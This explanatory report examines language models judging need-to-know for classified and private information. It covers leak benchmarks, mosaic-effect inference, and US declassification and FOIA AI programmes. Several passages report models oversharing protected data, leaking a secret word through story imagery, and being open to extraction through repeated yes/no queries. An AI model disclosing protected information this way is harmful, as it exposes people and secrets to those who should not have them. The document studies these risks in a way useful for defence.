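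On average, the assistants leaked 85% of the protected personal preferences and 77% of the booking details, but only 29% of the Social Security numbers and 17% of the credit card details. They seem to have protected what looks sensitive in any setting, which is closer to rating a document's sensitivity than to deciding who needs to see it. Card numbers may also have leaked less because they were less relevant to the tasks. A general's hotel booking looks as ordinary as anyone else's, but an enemy could use it to find out where the general will sleep.

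### Teaching restraint

Models don't have to leak this much. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 models on 117 scenarios, chosen because other models had overshared in them. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of the scenarios and included everything it was supposed to share in 81%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything in 97% but leaked in 98%. The paper also tested three simple safeguards, which reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points among the tasks that models attempted and made the models more useful.

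Fu and colleagues had less success with instructions. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut its leaks from 28% of cases to 21%, but also cut the share of needed items it passed on from 93% to 81%. When they told it to consider the sender's and recipient's roles before deciding on each item, it leaked in 22% of cases and passed on 85% of the needed items. Contextual integrity was therefore a somewhat better guide than a general warning.

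Training may work better than instructions. In 2025 Lan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and adjusts it to produce more of them. According to their abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), 700 invented examples were enough to reduce improper disclosures substantially without making the models worse at their tasks. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, whose cases the models had not trained on.

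Training can also undo this restraint. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model given extra training to be helpful may start to volunteer private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An agency that adapts a model to be more useful to its analysts would therefore have to retest the model's discretion.

### Whose norms?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that researchers have applied contextual integrity too loosely. They reviewed nine studies, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens. All nine used laws, policies or people's preferences in place of social norms, and none assessed whether the norms were justified, as Nissenbaum's theory requires. For example, a rule that doctors must report certain diseases may be justified because it serves public health, even if patients dislike it. ConfAIde also used only three of the theory's five parameters. None of the nine studies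 checked whether rewording a question or reordering the possible answers would change a model's reply.

Later tests are open to similar objections. In both CIMemories and AgentCIScope, a single model played all three people whose agreement decided what was improper, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three real people would be. Guo and colleagues also checked their cases against privacy laws, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would call a test of compliance. But human reviewers agreed with 82.5% to 95% of the labels in CI-Work, so those labels probably reflect ordinary office manners fairly well.

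An agency has less reason to worry about law standing in for norms, because its standard for need-to-know is legal. A bigger problem for an agency is that many of the test cases can be decided from the recipient's role alone. A landlord, for example, doesn't need to see a nursing licence. At an agency, two repair engineers may have the same job title, clearance and office, but only the one assigned to this radar needs the ferry paragraph.

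### Several rules at once

Companies usually record who may see what as permissions, and a model might at least be able to apply those. In 2025 researchers wrote a test with 40 kinds of permission, such as limits on a region or a budget, and had industry experts check that they were realistic. A model saw a user's permissions and a request, and chose between full access, partial access and refusal. GPT-4.1's F1 scores for the three answers fell from between 0.72 and 0.86 when it had one permission to apply to between 0.25 and 0.27 when it had five. One common mistake was misjudging what a permission covered, such as missing that access to the United States includes Texas.

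The scores for five permissions are suspiciously low, since guessing at random among three equally common answers would give an F1 of about 0.33. Another model, Mistral Small 3.1, wrote most of the questions and their answers, yet it got only 22% of the five-permission questions right. People reviewed the reasoning behind those answers but had to correct only about 750 of 20,000. Mistral's low score on questions it helped to write suggests that some of the answers were wrong. The drop in scores from one permission to five is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

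If each permission is a clear condition in a database, ordinary software can check five or fifty of them in a fraction of a second and will give the same answer every time. But someone must first write the conditions correctly.

### Check first or read first

Suppose the agency has an assistant that answers questions from its archive. It could let ordinary software check permissions before the model sees anything:

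1. Baker logs in, and the software looks up Baker's clearance, projects and groups.
2. It searches only the documents that Baker has permission to open.
3. The model reads the results and writes an answer.

Alternatively, the agency could leave the decision to the model:

1. Baker logs in, asks a question and says what it is for.
2. The software searches the whole archive.
3. The model reads the results together with the access policy and whatever the agency knows about Baker's role and task.
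4. It decides which passages Baker needs and writes an answer from those.

If the permissions are right, checking them first is safer. A model can't reveal the radar's range to Baker if it never received the paragraph about the lighthouse, however Baker words the question. In the other design, if the model reveals the range by mistake, no other check stops Baker from seeing it.

Now suppose the permissions are too broad, and everyone on the radar programme can open the whole memo. The software gives the model all three paragraphs, and the model may mention the range unasked while explaining the fault in the display. Without the assistant, Baker would have had to know about the memo and look for it to learn the range. A model that judged need-to-know might notice that the repair doesn't depend on the range and leave it out. The tests of office assistants suggest that it would often do this,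 but not reliably.

If the permissions are too narrow, the failure is harder to see. Ruiz is choosing a site that overlooks a shipping lane, but only repair staff may open the paragraph about the ferry. The software leaves it out, the model answers as if it didn't exist, and Ruiz may put a radar where every passing ferry can blank the display. Ruiz has no reason to appeal because nobody has refused him anything. A model that had read both the list of sites and the memo could notice that the ferry matters to Ruiz's choice.

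Both faults are hard to avoid with written permissions. *LLMAC* (2026) describes permissions based on job roles as simple to run but slow to adapt, and says the number of roles tends to grow rapidly. Permissions based on details of the user, document and situation are more precise but harder to manage. *LLMAC* proposes using a language model as a single layer that could combine the strengths of these systems. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed rules alone can't protect privacy, because a detail may be appropriate to share with a friend but not with a manager. This argument gives good reason to add judgment to the rules but little reason to remove them.

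An agency could use both, with software setting the outer limit and a model that may only withhold more. Suppose that, of the paragraphs Baker shouldn't see, the permissions let through 10% and the model would let through 20%. Of the paragraphs Baker should see, the permissions block 5% and the model would block 10%. If their errors are independent, then

wrongly shared = 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

wrongly withheld = 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%.

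The combination shares far less by mistake but withholds more than either would alone. The actual reduction in mistaken sharing would be smaller if both relied on the same out-of-date staff list. The combination also doesn't help Ruiz, because the model can't restore a paragraph that the permissions have removed. To help Ruiz, something with wider access would have to spot the connection and ask the paragraph's owner to consider sharing it.

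### The judge has to read the secret

Whoever decides whether Ruiz needs the ferry paragraph has to know roughly what it says. When people make these decisions, the person deciding usually already has the document, and each such person knows only a small part of the agency's information. A model that judged requests for the whole archive would need access to all of it. Someone who tricked the model or obtained its stored conversations could then get more secrets than any single employee has.

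The agency could give the model only descriptions of the documents. "Fault in radar display" would show that Baker needs the paragraph, but not that Ruiz does, because it doesn't mention ships. A description detailed enough to show that Ruiz needs the paragraph might itself be classified.

Another option is to use a separate model as the judge. It would read one document and one request, answer yes or no, and keep nothing afterwards. A different model would write the reply from the approved documents, so the judge could not quote the secret. Its answers would still carry some information, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). The agency would need to watch for people who send long series of closely related requests. It would also have to decide how to word refusals, because "you may not see the report on interference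 from ferries" reveals most of the report.

### Secrets inside the model

So far the model has only read documents while answering a question. The agency can delete the text afterward, and the model is the same as before. Training a model on the documents, however, changes its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Some of the documents' content becomes part of those weights, which are the same for everyone who uses the model.

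MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models such as Claude were already answering questions in classified settings, including about targets in Iran, but they had not been trained on the classified data they processed. The Pentagon expected such training to make models more accurate at military tasks. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need security clearances to see it, and a trial with unclassified data would come first. In May, Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) reported agreements about using AI on classified systems, which differs from training on classified data.

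The planned safeguards mainly keep secrets from people outside the military. According to daily.dev's summary of the report, experts thought that leaks to the public internet were manageable, but that it would be harder to control what passed between military departments with different levels of access. For example, a model might reveal an operative's identity to someone in another department who didn't need to know it. That person could have a Top Secret clearance and be using an approved computer.

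Checking permissions first wouldn't prevent this. The software can keep the operative's file out of a search, but the name may already be in the model's weights, which have no paragraphs to mark and no list of permitted readers. A crude answer, suggested by the rules for databases, is to treat everything the model writes as classified at the highest level of anything in its training data. That would keep out people without the right clearance, but it wouldn't show whether the remaining users needed the information.

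Researchers have tried to build permissions into the model itself. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes training a separate *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, for each access level. When someone logs in, the software loads only the adapters that person may use. *Permissioned LLMs* presents related methods and a way to measure how well they keep restricted knowledge separate, with tests on five public datasets.

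Adapters could plausibly separate one large programme from another, but they are too coarse for Baker and Ruiz, who work on the same radar and need different paragraphs of the same memo. They also have the same weakness as written permissions, since someone has to sort the documents into groups before training. It would be safer to train the shared model only on material that all its users may know, and let it look up the rest using each user's permissions. If Baker moves to another project, an administrator can then remove Baker from a list without retraining anything.

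## What does judging one document at a time miss?

Documents that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when read together. This is called the *mosaic effect*, and it has led to the loss of lives and missions as well as privacy. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) cites a military case in which an adversary used routine flight filings to anticipate a third of bombing missions. Changes prompted by an audit cut the share to one in twenty.

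### Three harmless records

Suppose the radar from the engineer's memo is going to an island called Skerry for the summer, and the military wants to keep this secret. Three offices each publish an unclassified record:

1. The test range's newsletter mentions that the radar crew will miss the summer fair because they are away from June to September.
2. A supply office's contract notice lists one K40 generator for delivery to Skerry harbour in the first week of June.
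3. A maintenance manual gives the K40 as the radar's power supply.

The newsletter gives dates but no place, and the contract notice names a place without mentioning the radar. Someone who reads the notice alongside the manual might suspect that the radar is going to Skerry, although the generator could be for something else. The newsletter makes the guess much stronger, because the crew leaves in the same month.

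Under the Obama administration's order, an agency may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items don't reveal. The radar's location would meet those standards if an original classifier concluded that an enemy could use it to do damage, and none of the three records gives the location on its own. If an officer copies all three onto one page, that page may therefore be Secret even though each record is unclassified.

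The rule helps the three offices less, because none of them has compiled anything. To protect the deployment, somebody has to notice the connection and withhold at least one record. Which one depends on what else is available. If a harbour notice reserved eleven beds for "range staff" from June to September, a reader could combine it with the newsletter and wouldn't need the generator manual. Withholding the newsletter would then block both routes to the secret, while withholding the manual would block only one. Al Ameen describes choosing what to withhold as finding a *minimum hitting set*, the smallest group of records that includes at least one from every route.

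### The argument in court

American courts have accepted arguments of this kind for decades. The Department of Justice's guide to FOIA distinguishes between compiling the government's own information and the *mosaic theory*, which also considers what is already public. If the detail about the generator came from the manufacturer's website, for example, the agency would have to rely on the mosaic theory. In 1982 an appeals court upheld the classification of a compilation about Army combat units. In 2017 a court accepted the State Department's argument that an expert on American diplomacy could use a gap in an alphabetical list to predict which country was missing.

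David Pozen wrote the first detailed study of the theory, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He found that agencies had asserted the theory more aggressively after September 11, 2001. He thought the theory "essentially valid" but objected that agencies' use of it was "unfalsifiable", conflicted with FOIA's purpose and text, and lent itself to abuse and overbreadth.

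If someone requests the newsletter, the agency can reply that a foreign analyst might combine it with something else. The agency won't want to name the other piece, since that would complete the mosaic. The requester can't prove that no such piece exists, and the judge has little basis for disagreeing with an intelligence official. The agency could give the same reply even about the menu for the summer fair. The State Department's claim about the alphabetical list was much better, because anyone could look at the list and try to fill the gap.

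Pozen wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely, although precedent was against it. Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people usually use it as an argument. The fact that pieces of information can combine doesn't establish that the information in this newsletter will combine with anything else.

The FBI once tested the theory on its own releases, in Operation Mosaic. Its director, William Webster, described the test in a 1982 article about how records released at different times could together expose informants or investigations. According to a FOIA request published as MuckRock's *Operation Mosaic*, the results had never become public, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed. Ryan Noah Shapiro sued for the files, and in 2019 an appeals court found that the FBI had not adequately explained why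 several of them fell outside his request (FindLaw's *Ryan Noah Shapiro, Appellant v. United States Department of Justice, Appellee*).

### Why better reading doesn't help

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether to release the contract notice. Neither the newsletter nor the manual is public on Monday, but both are on Tuesday. Releasing the notice might be safe on Monday and harmful on Tuesday, though its text is the same. A person or model that sees only the text has no reason to change their answer, so they would be wrong on one of the days, however well they read.

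An experienced reviewer may happen to remember the manual, but a model that starts afresh with each document won't. The usual tests would not expose this problem. For example, *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) lists 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from 514 texts. This is a stricter test than looking for names and numbers, but each inference comes from a single text. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, lists leakage by combination among the risks that researchers have covered least.

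### Searching the whole archive

A model that could search the archive might find the manual while reviewing the contract notice. But it could not check every combination, because ten thousand records contain about 167 billion groups of three. Even one false alarm per billion groups would produce about 167 false alarms. A model prone to imagining connections could also give an agency many more mosaic claims of the kind Pozen objected to.

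It would be more practical to start from the secret and work backwards. The model would identify the facts an outsider would need to deduce that the radar was going to Skerry, then look for records that supplied them. To do this, it must already have information about the deployment and about what other offices have released or are about to release.

The model also needs access to what is public outside the government, including local news and manufacturers' websites. Because ISOO forbids staff to enter classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, the agency would have to copy this material into a closed system and keep the copy up to date. Under the order, a leak does not automatically declassify the same information in government files. If a foreign newspaper reports the deployment, the model must still treat it as classified, but take into account that withholding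 the newsletter now protects much less. The model cannot search what a foreign intelligence service has collected privately.

A model given secrets may also reveal them in what it writes. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five leading models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a story. A second model then read the story and tried to pick the secret from two options. The word never appeared, but the stories' subjects and imagery allowed the second model to pick correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When told to hide the word actively, the models steered away from it, and that avoidance was detectable too. Short jokes leaked nothing. The leaks in stories are another reason to limit a model that judges secret documents to yes-or-no answers.

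Changing or withholding a record can itself reveal information. Al Ameen describes a retailer whose order numbers ran in sequence, which let investors estimate its sales. The company began skipping numbers, but timed counts of the orders exposed the skipping. A newsletter that stopped mentioning one crew might also give something away. Al Ameen had more success with true but vaguer statements, which hid every test secret from four language models. For the newsletter, "some staff will be away this summer" might be vague enough. However, each of Al Ameen's secrets appeared in only one statement, so it was much easier to hide than a secret that can be pieced together from several documents.

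### How well models combine the pieces

None of the published experiments discussed here used real state secrets, but a few tested the same kind of inference on personal and company facts. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 synthetic tasks that an assistant could complete with information from two to five tools. The tools' outputs revealed the sensitive conclusion only in combination. In their example, an assistant preparing an employee's expense report sees a restaurant bill, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete agreements. It then tells the employee's manager that the employee may be looking for another job.

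The six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. They averaged 20.4 on a 100-point scale that rewarded both finishing the task and keeping the conclusion secret. Cautionary instructions raised the average by only about 3.4 points. Special training raised scores by 16.2 points on a separate set of tasks.

An agency's own assistant could make the same mistake while answering an ordinary question about generators. According to DefenseScoop (2024), an audience member at a Pentagon symposium asked the head of the department's generative AI task force about models that combine unclassified data and unintentionally reveal classified information. The task force head said it was a popular question.

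The 88.6% is a poor guide to how often an outsider would succeed, because the researchers had made the right pieces available. Al Ameen's models had a harder task. They read the entire public record of each of 16 invented companies and answered up to 128 questions about its private affairs, such as whether it was preparing to raise money. Al Ameen tested six systems, four of them language models. For 56 of the questions (44%), no system gave a correct answer about any company. When the language models backed an answer with an exact quotation, they were right 49% to 73% of the time, depending on the model.

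Al Ameen also points out that a correct answer doesn't prove a leak. If a record answers a share *L* of the questions, a reader gets a share *A* of those right, and lucky guesses on the rest make up a share *G* of all the questions, then

score = *L* × *A* + *G*.

Most companies aren't about to be bought, so "no" is usually the right answer to a question about a takeover, even if the record contains nothing about one. Always giving the most common answer scored 479 out of 1,842, while the best language model scored 212. This comparison is a little unfair to the models because they had instructions to report when the evidence was insufficient. When Al Ameen added 64 articles that stated some of the missing facts in plain prose, each model gained about 200 to 255 correct answers.

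Models therefore seem to combine a few relevant pieces easily, but there is less evidence that they can find those pieces in a large record or infer what nobody has written down. None of the four models Al Ameen tested was among the strongest of 2026. Agents that search for themselves may do better. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that agents with web search could identify people from online profiles after researchers removed the directly identifying details.

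### Faster release and better guesses

In *AI and Declassification*, Adam Klein (2024) argues that language models could speed up declassification and also make it more dangerous. Klein, a former chair of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, expects human reviewers to need the help. The Obama presidential library holds 250 terabytes of digital records, compared with 4 terabytes in Clinton's. A model could suggest redactions and flag passages the government has already released elsewhere.

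Foreign governments can use models to guess the redacted text in the same releases. Guessing a hidden phrase from the words around it is similar to what language models learn to do in training, and a black box also shows how long the phrase is. If an agency later releases the document with fewer redactions, a model can learn from the text that was uncovered. A model can also work through far more releases than a small team of analysts. Klein accepts that most of its guesses might be wrong, but thinks a few good ones would justify the effort because analysts could investigate them. That is plausible, but Klein gives no measurements of how often such guesses succeed.

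Klein rejects a drastic cut in releases because it would damage public trust too much. One alternative is to replace each black box with a short description in square brackets, as two Canadian oversight bodies do, which hides the length of the removed text. Klein also wants agencies to use models to attack their own documents before releasing them. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a simple version, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tries to restore the hidden text. The score is the share of redacted word-pieces it recovers. But this score gives "the" as much weight as "Skerry", and the model sees only one document.

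An agency could adapt the idea to mosaics. It would give a model everything public, with and without the newsletter, and ask many times where the radar was going:

effect of the newsletter = share of correct answers with it − share without it.

If the model named Skerry in 60% of attempts with the newsletter and 55% without it, withholding the newsletter would achieve little. If the figures were 60% and 5%, the agency would have a good case, and a judge could examine it in private. This would partly answer Pozen's objection, since the test could show that the agency's claim is wrong. The test would not settle every dispute, because asking about the radar gives the model a hint that an outsider may not have, and a foreign service may hold pieces that the test left out. A release that passes this year might also fail against next year's models, a problem Klein compares to protecting today's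 encrypted secrets from future computers.

In October 2026, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that such a system might accelerate the "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary works out something sensitive from separately declassified pieces. Doubling the number of released records roughly quadruples the number of pairs and multiplies the number of groups of three by about eight. Most of those combinations are meaningless, and Wallin thinks the vast majority of information often isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to be a worry. But if reviewers release twice as much in the same time, they are less likely to notice the combinations that matter.

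### When the answer changes

The radar's location may stop being sensitive when a minister announces the deployment or when the crew comes home. Even if its classification is set to end with one of those events, software can act on this only if somebody records the event. The newsletter could wait until September, since a delay protects the deployment without misleading anyone.

Information can also become more sensitive. The manual's page about the generator might be harmless for years, until a crisis near Skerry gives an enemy a reason to look for the radar. If the agency has properly released the page, it can reclassify the page only under strict conditions. The agency head must personally approve the reclassification in writing and find that it will prevent "significant and demonstrable damage". The agency must also be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to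 it, which is hard to imagine for a manual that has been online for years.

If the agency has never released the page but someone has requested it under FOIA, the agency can still classify it, but only document by document, with the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official taking part or directing the work. A model that found a hundred new mosaics in requested files would therefore create a lot of work for these officials.

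A stored label records what somebody thought on the day they applied it. A model trained on old labels has the same weakness, because its weights don't change as events unfold. It may keep withholding the location if its training ended before the minister's announcement, or keep releasing the manual if its training ended before the crisis. Monthly retraining would be too slow for a crisis that began this morning. Looking up guidance is quicker, but it only helps if the guidance is up to date, and auditors have often found that it isn't. Some relevant events are also secret. If only twelve people know that the radar is going to Skerry, the model reviewing contract notices can't take that into account unless one of them decides to give it the information.

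## What are governments already handing over?

Of the agencies that have published details, the US State Department has handed the most decisions over to AI. In 2023 it declassified about 97,000 diplomatic cables from 1998 that no reviewer had read, because a model had scored them as safe. Other agencies mostly use AI to suggest what their staff should withhold, or are still testing it. None of these programmes uses AI to decide whether a particular person needs a document.

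### The 1998 cables

Jeffery Charlston, who headed the State Department's declassification reviewers, described the method for the American Historical Association (2023). Data scientists trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997, which people had also reviewed. The model sorts cables by their resemblance to earlier ones and doesn't generate text, so it is closer to the programs researchers tried on leaked cables than to a chatbot. Charlston says it doesn't understand what it sorts.

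*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes how the department used the model, which gives each cable a score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means the cable resembles those that reviewers declassified, and a score near 1 means it resembles those they exempted. The department treated scores below 0.10 as "confidently declassify" and scores above 0.90 as "confidently exempt", and a person read the cables in between.

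The model scored the 121,536 cables from 1998, a year's work for the reviewers, in 20 minutes. It put 72,891 in the group to declassify, 1,427 in the group to exempt and 47,218 in a middle group. In the equivalent middle group for 1997, the team had found cables on which experts might disagree or want more information. The model also had trouble classifying cables that contained other agencies' secrets. After reviewers had checked about 2.5% of the 1998 cables, the data scientists retrained the model on the results, and the middle group shrank from 39% of the cables to 8%.

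The department partly addressed the problem of old labels before the first run. Reviewers read a sample of the 1998 cables, and the data scientists retrained the model on those new decisions. It could then pick up subjects that were new in 1998 and concerns that were current in 2023.

The department accepted the model's result for 80% of the cables, all of them declassified, and people decided the other 20%. Reviewers read every cable that the model scored for exemption or in the middle, but only a random sample of those it scored as safe. Charlston's statement that human experts would always exercise "final judgment" was therefore true for exemptions but not for most declassifications.

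### How often the reviewers agreed

Reviewers checked the model's results once before the retraining and once after it:

| Check | Model's result | Cables checked | Agreement expected from tests | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Declassify | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| First | Exempt | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Second | Declassify | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Second | Exempt | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

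The 99.5% is less impressive than it looks, because the department declassified 98% of the cables, so a program that cleared every cable would have matched 98% of the final decisions. In the second check, reviewers objected to about ten of the 2,037 cables the model had cleared. At that rate, they would have stopped about 490 of the 97,000 cables that went through unread. The department exempted about 2,400 others, so the model may have missed roughly one in six of the cables that needed protection.

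That estimate is based on ten cables, and the true number could easily be half that or nearly double. Other agencies may also have withheld some of the cables. Nobody knows how many secrets the reviewers would have missed if they had read all 121,536 themselves.

The 58.1% figure reflects reviewers' disagreement with about 170 of the 405 exemptions. Stehle and colleagues attribute this to the reviewers misreading the declassification guidance. They write that the problem went away once the department had gone over the policy with the reviewers, but they give no new figure. Charlston had expected the model to draw attention to human inconsistency, and here it apparently did. Still, human review is a weaker check on a model if the reviewers are the ones corrected when the two disagree. In this case the correction also favoured withholding.

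Officials have usually quoted a single figure. Eric Stein, the deputy assistant secretary in charge, said the model matched human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, according to FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*, an article that Microsoft underwrote. ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot* quotes him as saying that some of the remaining 3% were faults in the data rather than wrong decisions. But the overall figure hides a weaker result for exemptions, since only 81% of those the model made in the 1997 test were correct. Charlston says this was deliberate, because a person would look at every exemption anyway.

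### From cables to files and requests

By June 2024 the model had gone through 450,000 cables. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that officials were adapting the model to other kinds of file and improving a second one, which picks out cables that other agencies need to see. They promised that people would always label training data, check samples, read the cables the model was unsure about and watch for new topics.

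Cables were the easiest place to start because they have a uniform format, they have always been digital, and the department had years of past decisions to train on. Emails and their attachments are much less uniform. The department has published no agreement figures for the later cables or for other files, so the results from 1998 may not hold for them.

The department was more careful with FOIA requests, although it had over 20,000 of them pending. Stehle and colleagues call FOIA review "a highly specialized task" and chose to automate the steps around it. For each new request, their matching tool looks for similar requests the department has already handled and records it has already published. Staff decide whether the matches are useful. If they aren't, staff can run the search they would have run anyway, so a mistake wastes a few minutes of their time without revealing anything.

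### A separate model for each exemption

The Pentagon funded a different design from the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), which built prototypes that use a separate small model for each exemption in a declassification guide. The software highlights passages in a document and labels each with the exemption it may fall under. Reviewers can hover over a passage to see why the software picked it. In a demonstration on unclassified records from the Vietnam War, one exemption's filter looked for Agent Orange and napalm, and another's looked for neutral countries.

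ARLIS argues that a single large model would be harder to explain, and that the agency would have to replace all of it if it went wrong. With separate models, staff could fix the one for napalm and leave the rest alone. ARLIS also separates exemptions that software could apply by itself, such as those based on a list of forbidden words, from those that will always need a person. It says technology "will never supplant humans" in declassification.

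In Federal News Network's *DoD study sees ‘big breakthrough’ with using AI for declassification* (2024), J.D. Smith, who ran the Pentagon's records and declassification division, described the study's results as a breakthrough. Smith's example was the word "kiloton", which means one thing in a report about grain and another in a report about nuclear weapons. A keyword search can't tell the two uses apart, so this is real progress over the older tools. But almost any current language model could make that distinction, and someone still has to judge the harm, including whether the sentence about the weapon would help an enemy today.

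The most promising idea was to combine the prototypes with the State Department's model. In that model, a cable that scores 0.55 goes to a reviewer with no explanation of what the problem might be. The Pentagon's software would mark the relevant passage and name a possible exemption. ARLIS planned to continue the work until June 2026, including on systems for classified material. It has published descriptions of the tools but no accuracy figures.

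The Energy Department has a tool for people marking documents as well as for those reviewing old ones. It helps derivative classifiers find information classified under the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025). The board, which advises the President and Congress on declassification, gives no figures for how well the tool works.

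### The Pentagon's pilot

On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to begin a small deployment of "an automated security classification capability" within six months. The Air Force's top civilian official will oversee the pilot of the software, called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). In the memo, which DefenseScoop's reporters saw, Feinberg complained that outdated procedures lead to wrong classifications and keep useful data confined to separate parts of the department.

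If the pilot succeeds, Feinberg wants ACME to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. The published extracts from the memo don't settle whether ACME would make those decisions or be a place where people record their own and look up earlier ones. DefenseScoop's reporters add that this responsibility has historically belonged to specially designated officials, which suggests that software would take it over. But Feinberg describes ACME as "artificial intelligence-aided tools", and Obama's order still reserves the first decision for an individual with written authority.

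*Air Force posts ACME RFI*, published by IC News, reports that on 28 August the Air Force asked companies for information about an "AI-assisted" capability that would manage classification from the first decision to declassification. The service wanted to share data faster for Joint All Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect its forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Companies had one week to reply. The Air Force was still asking who could solve the problems, yet five weeks later Feinberg's memo described ACME as something the Air Force had created. The system may have been partly built, but it isn't clear how much of it exists.

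The notice also mentions a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, a figure often cited alongside the memo. We can infer little about those pages from the State Department's success, because its cables needed no scanning, and the researchers at Lincoln Laboratory found that old scans are full of misread letters.

ACME grew out of, or at least alongside, an Air Force project called Battering Ram. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, explained in AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* (2025) that most classification guides are on paper, so the people who write them can't easily compare them with others, and that some guides allow the same document to be either unclassified or Top Secret. To solve this, Battering Ram turns the guides into a database that lists the conditions for each classification level. According to the Public Interest Declassification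 Board, it can also detect where a guide conflicts with policy, generate rules from the guides and produce evidence for a decision.

Much of this would be useful even if no model judged a document. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, merged 65 guides into one that its staff can search online, and removed duplicate and conflicting entries. Auditors have found employees who didn't know their agency's guide existed, and a searchable guide would help them more than a sophisticated model working from a bad one.

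A rule made from such a database would catch a sentence in the engineer's radar memo that gives the range in kilometres, but not the one about the lighthouse. Nothing in the database would apply to the ferry paragraph. If ACME suggested a level anyway and a busy official accepted it, the software would in practice have made the original decision under the official's name.

Josh Wallin, the researcher who warned about adversaries combining declassified pieces, thinks automation could reduce both overclassification and underclassification. But Wallin told DefenseScoop that mistakes could happen faster, and that wrongly marked information might reach allies with weaker security. Wallin also questioned the pilot's short length. In November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported the rollout as a way to manage a growing volume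 of classified material. The Pentagon has released no accuracy figures for ACME or Battering Ram, and it did not immediately answer when DefenseScoop asked which AI models the pilot would use.

### Redaction in FOIA offices

Language models have a more direct role in answering requests from the public. The Washington Post investigated this in September 2026, and Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, summarises what it found:

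| Agency | Tool |
|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection | One from Google, which the agency is acquiring |
| Interior Department | Tools from Microsoft |
| Justice Department | Tools from Veritone, an AI company |
| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | FRED, which it is developing with an unnamed contractor |

All four agencies still have employees review what the AI recommends. They expect the tools to cut processing times significantly. With the partial exception of HHS, none has published a measurement of how often its tool redacts the right things.

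HHS has said the most about its work. Its FOIA report for 2026 described a pilot in which a large language model decides whether a record is relevant to a request and identifies the exemptions that may apply. The department's Medicare and Medicaid agency was building another tool for the exemptions that cover trade secrets, personal privacy and privacy in law-enforcement records. HHS promised that qualified FOIA staff would test and review everything the AI produced. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026) reported on 30 November that the testing was under way.

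HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* appears to describe the same pilot in detail. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the department's name for the software. The system takes in records in many formats, removes duplicates, proposes redactions and gives a reason for each one. Human analysts then review and approve all its suggestions.

In one test, the software processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, or roughly eleven per page. If an analyst took five seconds to approve or reject each one, the review would take about 207 hours, or more than five working weeks. The analyst would also have to read the rest of each page to find names the software had missed. HHS could make the review much faster by letting analysts approve redactions in bulk, but then they wouldn't be judging each one.

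HHS reports that the software left no name, personal address or identifying number visible in the pages people checked. It doesn't say how many pages they checked, and the wording implies that they didn't check all of them, at least in this test, which fits poorly with a promise to review every suggestion. A tool that blacked out every word would get the same result, and HHS doesn't report how many of the software's redactions were unnecessary.

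HHS claims an error rate below 5%, which it calls the highest accuracy standard, but it doesn't define an error. The rate could be the share of redactions that were wrong, which would allow up to 7,440 wrong redactions in that batch, or the share of documents with a mistake in them, which would allow up to 55 of the 1,102 documents. Requesters can't tell which of these very different levels of performance HHS achieved.

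The National Institutes of Health uses software that finds a face in a video and hides it for as long as it appears. This is a much simpler task, and an employee can check the result by watching the video. According to FedScoop, HHS also listed an AI agent for FOIA responses at its Health Resources and Services Administration, which had not yet deployed it.

### The argument from volume

Officials make much the same case for all of these programmes. They say records are growing far faster than the number of people who can read them, so a model has to do some of the reading.

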